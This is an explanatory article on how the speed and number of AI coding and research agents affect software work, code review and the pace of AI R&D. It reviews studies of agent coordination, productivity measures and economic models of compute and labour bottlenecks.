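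Suppose a feature needs 12 small changes, the agent writes 6,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning, and the developer then spends three minutes reading and testing each one. At 50 tokens per second, each round takes five minutes and the feature takes an hour. At 750 tokens per second, the agent writes each change in eight seconds and the feature takes about 38 minutes. The developer is only 1.6 times as fast, but has read every line and never had to wait long enough to start something else.

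Cerebras profits from faster output, and Chieng offers no measurements of this way of working. The argument is still good for work the developer needs to understand, because reading code while it is new takes less effort than reconstructing its purpose later. It applies less to teams that require a second person's approval, since that person still has to find time to read the changes.

### Where teams can drop review, and what they risk

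Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on what happens if the code fails, how long it will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. Applied to different projects, this gives roughly the following:

| Project | What a mistake may cost | Reasonable human review |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype or personal tool without users | An hour of the developer's time | A look at key parts, with good tests |
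| One developer's product with paying users | Lost customers or data | Careful reading of logins, payments and stored data |
| Old system with many users and a large team | Outages, large losses, years of extra maintenance | A second person for all risky changes, and AI review for routine ones |

Steinberger's way of working best fits the first row and the parts of the second where mistakes are easy to undo. Small, closely steered changes make sense in all three rows, but matter most in old systems, where agents are most likely to miss an unwritten rule. Osmani warns that teams often keep the habits of the first row for months after their project has gained users.

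It is hard to show that less human review does damage. As human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of repairs after merging. This is the best independent evidence for reviewing less. It may mean that the AI reviewers did the job well enough, or that many of the earlier human reviews had turned up few problems.

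But reversals are a coarse measure, because a change can slow a system or confuse customers for months without anybody reversing it. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones.

AI reviewers remove the wait. In public projects, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found a median time to the first AI review of 1.2 minutes when the writing and reviewing agents were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. But a single reviewer may miss a lot. Osmani cites an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Together they flagged 617 places in the code, 93.4% of which were each flagged by only one reviewer. Some of these were surely false alarms, but if even half were real problems, each tool overlooked most of what the others found.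 Using two different reviewers is therefore sensible, and agreement between two copies of the same model is weak evidence that a change is safe.

The loss of shared knowledge would take longer to notice. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said their reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. A company might do well for a year with engineers who learned the system before agents wrote most of it, and then have trouble replacing them. No study has yet followed a company long enough to measure this.

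A team that can't review every change can choose which ones to review. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors get an AI review and fix what it finds before asking a colleague to review. Osmani cites a study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in which about 28% were simple enough to merge almost immediately. If a reviewer who receives 9.9 changes a day could leave that share to automated checks, about 7.1 would remain, and the average time in the queue would fall from ten days to about a third of a day. The risk is that a dangerous change can look routine and be left to automated checks. The login fix, for example, might be a single line that passes every test.

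## Faster workers or more workers

A company can get more work out of its AI agents by making each one faster or by running more of them. One agent running at ten times the ordinary speed writes as many tokens per hour as ten ordinary agents, and it can do any work they could by taking their jobs in turn. But ten ordinary agents often can't replace one fast agent, because many jobs consist of steps that each need the result of the step before.

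Suppose a research project would take one person 100 days. For 40 of those days, the researcher tries a method, finds out why it fails, changes it and tries again, and these steps must happen in order. The other 60 days go to work that anyone could do at any time, such as cleaning data. Ten people, or even a thousand, would need at least 40 days, because extra people can't shorten the steps that must happen in order. One person who does everything ten times as fast would need 10 days.

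Larger teams also lose time to explaining, waiting and duplicated work. Economists often describe all these losses with an exponent a, so that N workers produce N^a times as much as one. Ten times the staff produces ten times as much if the exponent is 1, five times as much if it is 0.7, and twice as much if it is 0.3. Workers who are each ten times faster produce ten times as much whatever the exponent. To match that by hiring, a company would need 27 times the staff at an exponent of 0.7, and over 2,000 times at 0.3.

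The exponent probably falls as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, assume 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and engineers, and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Output then rises 5^0.7 = 3.1-fold in the first company and 50^0.3 = 3.2-fold in the second, so adding 196,000 people to the larger company achieves about the same proportional gain as adding 3,200 to the smaller one. These exponents are guesses, but they illustrate how quickly the value of extra staff could fall.

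### Four measures of the same gain

The difference between faster workers and more workers also matters for measuring how much AI helps. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four possible meanings of such a productivity claim.

Suppose each of ten researchers works 40 hours a week with AI. They spend 20 hours planning, reading results and meeting, and 20 hours directing agents that write code. Writing all of that code by hand would take each researcher 140 hours. But much of it is for extra charts and side experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, and the part that matters would take only 40 hours by hand. The same team then gets these scores:

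| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | Lines of code from AI, as a share of all lines | 95% |
| Speedup on current work | Time to redo last week's work without AI: (20 + 140) / 40 | 4 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | Staff needed to achieve as much without AI | 1.8 |
| Serial labour acceleration | Speed at which the same staff would have to work to achieve as much without AI: (20 + 40) / 40 | 1.5 |

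The parallel figure assumes an exponent of 0.7 (1.8^0.7 is about 1.5). With an exponent of 0.3, the team would need nearly four times the staff to match the 1.5-fold gain.

AI doing 95% of the work would mean a 20-fold speedup only if people would otherwise have done all of this work themselves, and if their remaining share took a twentieth of their time. In the example, the researchers still spend all 40 hours working. Greenblatt raised the distinction after Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from a staff survey without explaining which kind it meant. Greenblatt prefers serial labour acceleration for judging how close AI companies are to automating research.

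### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to estimate how much faster AI research would go with workers who are both faster and more numerous. They are interested in algorithmic progress, which means better methods for building and training models, as opposed to gains from using more chips. They compare three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
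|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. It has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff are 50 times slower than NormalCorp's, so they get about a week's work done in a year. The number of chips varies to keep total computing power equal across the three companies, so any difference in progress must come from labour.

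Thinking speed accounts for only part of the factor of 50. Greenblatt attributes a factor of 3 to working around the clock, and the remaining factor of about 17 includes better coordination and the use of weaker models to finish some tasks faster. For comparison, a model producing 50 tokens per second already writes about 15 times as fast as a person speaks, although it may need far more words than a person to solve the same problem.

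The argument starts from the intuition that SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match all of SlowCorp's progress. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big an improvement as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. In both cases, working time increases 50 times, the additional staff roughly triple output, and the quality of the staff improves. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

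These estimates already assume that a shortage of chips limits AutomatedCorp. Its staff have 50 times the working time, and extra staff multiply output by 3.2, which together gives 160 times the labour, before counting any improvement in quality. If progress is only 20 times as fast, most of that labour adds little.

### Whether speeding up helps as much as slowing down hurts

The argument depends on the two improvements being similar, and they might not be, for several reasons. Greenblatt gives the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its harvest with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. If AI companies have already found a good balance between staff and chips, extra labour might also add little. Greenblatt doubts this, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model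 from 2012, and researchers have kept finding good uses for it.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replies that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the best current models, not on total computing power. The commenter says this number has hardly grown because the models grew too, and doubts that researchers could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019. Greenblatt suggests that a company short of chips could aim for a smaller final model, so that it could run many experiments near that size. Using a thousandth of the computing power would set it back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it could make that up in under three months, but this assumes that the smaller experiments allow such a pace.

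SlowCorp also has problems with no counterpart at AutomatedCorp. People need time to get into a project, and a large training run can take longer than a week. Greenblatt recommends giving SlowCorp two weeks and ignoring limits on how fast it can train models, but it is hard to stop these problems from influencing one's intuition. Some readers also objected that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. Nobody today has methods suited to that ratio. A company that had always worked with it would have automated most of its experiments long ago, so it would do much better than a present-day company suddenly given the same ratio. Greenblatt's estimate of a tenfold handicap for SlowCorp may therefore be too high.

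Staff quality also changes unevenly. SlowCorp loses all its exceptional researchers, while AutomatedCorp gets more people of a kind NormalCorp already has. If a few exceptional people supply most of the good ideas, SlowCorp's loss matters more than AutomatedCorp's gain.

Doubts about the huge workforce matter less. If AutomatedCorp's extra staff raised output by only 50% instead of 3.2-fold, it would still have 75 times NormalCorp's labour because of its speed. In a comment on the website of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the argument, a reader named Jonathan Mann predicted strongly diminishing returns from adding workers, because discoveries often depend on conceptual insights that are hard to reach by working in parallel. That is a good reason to doubt the value of 200,000 copies, but a faster researcher would still reach such insights sooner, unless they depended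 on experiments that take as long as before.

In his best defence of the argument, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have the same chips. They could use the same thought experiment to ask whether thinking at human speed would help them much, and humans know that it would. Unless there is evidence that faster thinking stops being useful at about human speed, humans should expect a similar gain from thinking even faster. Such evidence would have to come from a detailed understanding of how research uses labour and chips, or from experiments that vary the amount of each.

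It is therefore hard to believe both that SlowCorp would achieve very little and that AutomatedCorp would gain very little. But the argument doesn't establish a speedup of 10 or 20 times. Someone who thinks a well-adapted SlowCorp would be only four times slower has no reason to expect more than a modest speedup from AutomatedCorp.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math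 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI fit about 100 agent-years of work (880,000 agent-hours) into 88 hours by running 10,000 agents in parallel. The true total may be lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 tokens per second each, which is close to the speed of an ordinary service. They may have written faster at times, because that average includes any time they spent running code.

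The work was partly sequential, however. A group of nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Some of the agents' best starting points therefore came from earlier results and were not available at the beginning.

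The run shows that many copies can search for a difficult proof very quickly, at least when a computer can check the answer and good ideas spread between groups. It's unclear how many copies were necessary, because OpenAI reports no comparison with 1,000 agents and switched to a better version of the model partway through. The Euler solution took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, but the problems differ too much to calculate an exponent from them.

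This run also doesn't show how much time faster output would have saved. At 41 tokens per second, 88 hours is enough time to write about 13 million tokens one after another. At 750 tokens per second, the same tokens would take under five hours. Whether the whole run would have shortened that much depends on how long the agents waited for code to run, for new instructions and for each other, which OpenAI doesn't report. Running all 10,000 agents at that speed would also have required far more chips.

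### What coordination costs

Agents that work well alone can interfere with each other. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, describe a program that fails to apply a discount. One agent adds the discount where the program calculates prices, and another adds it at the checkout. Either edit alone fixes the program, but together they apply the discount twice. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that each agent's work looks correct on its own branch, so such faults appear only when the branches merge.

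Li and colleagues prove a minimum for how much of the benefit of agents' edits a coordinator can keep. If the parts of a program can be sorted into k groups so that no two parts in a group affect each other, the coordinator can accept all the edits in the group with the largest total benefit. This keeps at least 1/k of the edits' combined individual benefits. If ten agents edit ten parts that all affect each other, every part needs its own group, so the guarantee falls to a tenth, and in the worst case the ten agents achieve no more in a round than one agent would.

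How much time a team saves depends on how it divides the work. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, express this as

T = W + αC.

W is the time taken by the longest series of jobs that must be done in order, because one needs another's result or because the same agent does them. C is the amount of information agents need from each other, and α is its weight. Splitting the work more finely tends to reduce W but increases C. On 28 programming projects, a system that gave closely connected files to the same agent was 1.8 times as fast as working in sequence on small projects and 2.1 times as fast on larger ones. It also passed more tests and cost 28% to 35% less. Dividing the larger projects by file alone made the work 1.6 times as fast and cost 60% more. These times exclude testing, so generating output eight times as fast would probably have saved more time than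 any of these teams did.

A team of agents can take longer than a single agent. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), one agent finished a small project and passed all its tests, while a manager with four agents took 15% longer to do the same. On a harder project, the team took 4.6 times as long as the single agent but passed 32% of the tests instead of 4%. In an example with eight agents, several changed the same module and the manager lost control of how the work was divided.

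Communication can grow much faster than the number of agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token costs rose with the square of the number of agents, while accuracy often rose at first and then fell. If each of 10,000 agents sent one message to every other agent, they would send about 100 million messages. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million while working on Navier–Stokes, or one per agent every 20 minutes, so most pairs of agents can't have discussed their work individually.

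Cursor, which makes a code editor, had similar trouble in experiments with coding agents, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Twenty agents shared a list of tasks, and each had to lock the list before claiming one. They spent most of their time waiting and got about as much done as two or three agents would. That corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, close to the one that Greenblatt and Lifland use for a company of many thousands. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out without communicating with each other. With this setup, hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin doesn't say how long a smaller team would have needed, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

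Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* shows how much the exponent can change within a single project. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for just under $20,000. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini made the extra agents useful again by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent hit different bugs.

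The largest controlled comparison supports this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets. In financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, the best teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, teams scored 39% to 70% lower. They also scored 2% to 15% lower at fixing software.

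Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The models of late 2026 are much better than those in the study, so they may gain less from teamwork on the same tasks. But the study measured success rather than elapsed time. A company may still want several agents on a job that one could complete, to get it done sooner.

Letting one agent think for longer is often a better use of tokens than splitting them among several agents. *PACE* (2026) discusses a study by Tran and Kiela in which agents answered questions that require several steps of reasoning. With 100 tokens for thinking, too few to finish the reasoning, a group of debating agents scored about 8 percentage points higher than a single agent. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 2 to 4 points higher. Longer thinking normally means a longer wait, so faster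 output is especially useful for a single agent.

### Spending the same chips on speed or copies

A company with a limited number of chips has to choose between fewer fast AI researchers and more slow ones. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, an AI researcher at 50 times human speed needs about 10 H100 chips, and one at human speed needs a fifth of a chip. A company with 2 million chips for this work could run 200,000 fast researchers or 10 million slow ones. If output grows with the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.3, having 50 times as many researchers increases output only 3.2 times, so the fast group would achieve about 15 times as much as the slow group.

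This comparison leaves out the extra cost of speed, since smaller batches get fewer tokens out of each chip. If a service is s times as fast and charges k times as much per token, an agent that writes all the time costs s × k times as much per hour. For the same money, the fast group achieves

s^(1−a) / k^a

times as much as the slow one.

With OpenAI's Fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed and twice the price, an agent can cost five times as much per hour as a standard one. With GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, at six times the speed and six times the price, it can cost 36 times as much. The budget for 180 standard agents pays for 36 Fast agents or 5 Ultrafast ones. The table gives the output of each group as a multiple of what one standard agent produces:

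| Exponent | 180 standard agents | 36 Fast agents | 5 Ultrafast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate tasks) | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 31 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| 0 (one chain of steps) | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |

At these prices, standard agents are best when the exponent is above about 0.57, and Ultrafast agents are best when it is below about 0.44. But if agents spend half their time running tests, Ultrafast makes them only 1.7 times as fast, so it beats standard agents only when the exponent is below 0.23.

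On a large project, a company could also combine the two, using standard agents for separate tasks and a fast one for whatever is holding up the rest. When Carlini's 16 agents were all stuck on the same kernel bug, a single agent in a service like Fast mode would have cost less than a third as much to run. It might also have fixed the bug sooner, because no other agents would have been overwriting its changes.

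## Experiments: the computing power and the time they need

An AI laboratory can't give all its chips to agents, because it also needs them for experiments. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new idea will improve a model, so they usually train one model with the idea and one without, and compare the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 and that the final training of the models it released took 10%.

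Faster output helps a lot with short experiments but hardly at all with long ones. Suppose an agent needs 90 minutes to plan an experiment, write the code and analyse the result, and spends nearly all of that time writing tokens. At 15 times the output speed, it needs about six minutes. If the experiment trains a model for 20 hours, the whole round falls from 21.5 hours to 20.1. If the training takes only ten minutes, the round falls from 100 minutes to 16.

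The length of a training run depends on how many calculations it needs and how many chips work on it. More chips shorten it only up to a point, because training consists of many small updates to the model's weights, and each update starts from the weights the last one produced. Chips can share the work of one update but can't begin the next until it is finished. The extra chips also have to come from other experiments.

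The longest wait is for the final training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A laboratory that designed its next model in a day would still have to wait for this run. In the meantime, it could improve its existing model with further training, or find methods that reach the same capability with less training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes three months to train now would take one month next year on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds such workarounds plausible, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how much these workarounds can help.

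### How labour and computing power combine

Economists use a production function to calculate output from the amounts of labour and equipment used. For AI research, the output is the pace of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research labour L and experiment compute C, the computing power available for experiments. Here all three are multiples of their present levels.

The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

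R = L^a × C^(1−a).

With a = 0.5, four times the labour doubles the pace of progress, and 10,000 times the labour multiplies it by 100. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but the pace has no upper limit.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for one:

R = [(1−α) × L^ρ + α × C^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight of computing power, and ρ determines how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour could make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With computing power fixed at its present level, progress then approaches α^(1/ρ) and can't exceed it.

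Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for several values of ρ, with α = 0.5. The table adds the pace of progress with 10 and 1,000 times the labour:

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
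| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Except in the first row, the choice of function makes little difference at ten times the labour, but it makes a very large difference in forecasts that involve millions of AI researchers.

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace. One study of American manufacturing found a σ of about 0.7. Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold and workers didn't become smarter or faster. A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping a hopeless one early. Forethought therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. Its objections are good, but its own range is a guess based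 on reasoning and conversations with researchers.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In the article that distinguishes the different notions of uplift, from Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas function for AI research:

algorithmic progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If everyone at the laboratory works four times as fast and the number of chips stays the same, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. But models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

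The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible too:

| Labour exponent | Algorithmic progress with 4 times the serial labour | Overall AI progress | Serial labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 times |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of up to about 30 times. The formula gives the pace at one moment and does not account for the possibility that ideas may get harder to find.

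The formula also gives a rough idea of what faster output could do for a laboratory. If all research work except the experiments became 15 times as fast, algorithmic progress would become 4.4 times as fast and overall progress 3.3 times as fast. With the other two exponents, overall progress would become 1.8 or 4.8 times as fast.

But if writing tokens takes up only a third of the working time, Amdahl's law reduces the 15-fold gain in output speed to a 1.45-fold gain in labour. Algorithmic progress then rises by 23% and overall progress by 15%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar figure, with overall progress rising by 15% to 20% if engineering becomes 1.6 times as fast.

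### An attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, from how laboratories respond to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Laboratories should therefore have bought far more of it per employee if chips can easily replace researchers, and nearly the same amount if the two only work in fixed proportions.

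The data contain 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) is 2.58, which means that when labour became 10% more expensive relative to computing power, laboratories used about 28% more computing power per employee. This suggests that labour and chips can replace each other quite easily, so a shortage of chips would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

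However, models also grew enormously over those years, so an experiment the size of the best model of the day needs far more computing power now than it did in 2014. These near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and laboratories spent more on them anyway. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that progress depends on the number of such experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

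So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing power. They assumed that it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, so in their data the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power went to experiments, which implies a very different ratio, though the two sources may define research differently. The first result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. With another method, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and chips weak complements.

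Forethought argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is fairly strong evidence that σ isn't zero. It doesn't show that σ is high, because the field also added researchers over that period, and they may have made up for the missing experiments at considerable cost.

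In a September 2026 paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call their own earlier findings inconclusive. The best way to settle the question would be for a laboratory to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

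To see how the answers would help, suppose a manager expects progress to double if labour and computing power both double. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, doubling only the labour would raise progress by 46%, and doubling only the computing power would raise it by 37%. If σ were zero and the laboratory had a balanced mix of the two, doubling either one alone would add nothing. Managers could be wrong, but they know which of their projects are waiting for chips.

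Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. The paper recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers, and how much limited computing power and long training runs slow their research. These reports would help, but a breakdown of spending alone wouldn't show how well small experiments predict large ones.

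### Thirty copies of everyone, thirty times as fast

People who run such experiments can also estimate the effect. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee did all the work, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

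| Researcher | Normal AI progress | Time it would take with the AI workers | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Forethought puts the speedup from 900 times the labour at 2 to 20 times. Greenblatt's formula similarly implies that 30 times the serial labour, without counting the extra copies, would make overall progress about 4.7 times as fast.

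Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so adding people to design more of them would be of limited help. Others mentioned diminishing returns and the difficulty of dividing work among so many workers. In robotics and other fields that need data from the physical world, collecting it would be slow however many AI workers there were.

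The researchers disagreed most about how much more research the AI workers could do with the same chips. One researcher estimated that eliminating bugs from experiments would make the experimental part of a project 5% faster, while two others estimated that it would make it two to five times as fast. One thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would save almost nothing, while another thought it would make them ten times as fast. Much depends on whether results from small experiments hold for larger models. For example, one researcher said that training on human feedback improves large models but may not improve one as small as GPT-2.

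Several interviewees noted that small experiments take longer to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments would gain less, because teams usually find bugs at a small scale before starting the expensive run.

The sample was only five people from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought thinks they expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. The interviews also predate today's agents. The scenario makes progress easier by providing extra chips to run the AI workers, which a real laboratory would have to buy or take from its experiments.

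### Thinking more between experiments

Choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose them. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as selecting the best training data for a small language model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in all. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert on each task set the standard.

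The main score is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Each attempt runs one experiment at a time on a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the chip time on the same hardware, not needing half as many chips.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models have become much quicker at reaching a good solution, but the quality of the best solution they find within the budget, ignoring the chip time used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

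A model can raise its multiplier by thinking more. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 with low, medium and maximum reasoning, and the multiplier rose at each step. They then required the model to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with chip time as maximum reasoning alone (confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18). The interval is wide enough that the extra thinking may have had no effect on efficiency, but the model's behaviour changed in sensible ways. It read more of the literature, wrote down numerical predictions before the results arrived, and decided in advance when it would stop a failing run.

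Faster output makes it easier to fit this kind of thinking into the time an experiment takes. At 50 tokens per second, a model needs 67 minutes to write 200,000 tokens, so it could write only 60,000 during a 20-minute experiment. At 750 tokens per second, it could write all 200,000 in under five minutes and still have time to stop the experiment if it found a better idea. TasteVal didn't test different speeds, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

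A researcher who could fully predict an experiment's result wouldn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that random variation allows. Their predictions still can't replace most experiments, but they may let researchers skip some of the least promising ones.

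TasteVal's tasks have a quick, reliable score, which makes them easier than real AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified had a genuinely new component. So far, the models mostly save chip time by combining and adjusting known methods well.

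### Chips for workers or for experiments

The compute multiplier leaves out the chips needed to generate the AI researcher's own tokens. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average. At $2.50 an hour, 40 hours of chip time account for at most $100 of that, so running the model costs more than running the experiments. The extra thinking by Opus 5.0 added roughly $140 per attempt. If that thinking made chip time go 1.38 times as far, it saved 11 of the 40 hours, worth about $28.

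On a single chip, the extra thinking costs about five times as much as the computing power it saves. But a larger experiment doesn't necessarily take more tokens to think about. If the same experiments ran on 100 chips, the same tokens would save about $2,800. A laboratory should therefore spend far more on thinking before a large experiment than before a small one. The comparison also changes with a human researcher, because an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary.

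The AI workers in a laboratory can together use many chips. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, which can't have been more than 1%, so the final share could have been anything from a small fraction to most of the total.

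Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress speeds up by 25% if agents make a laboratory's staff 1.5 times as fast. But if those agents take 39% of the chips that used to run experiments, progress returns to its original pace.

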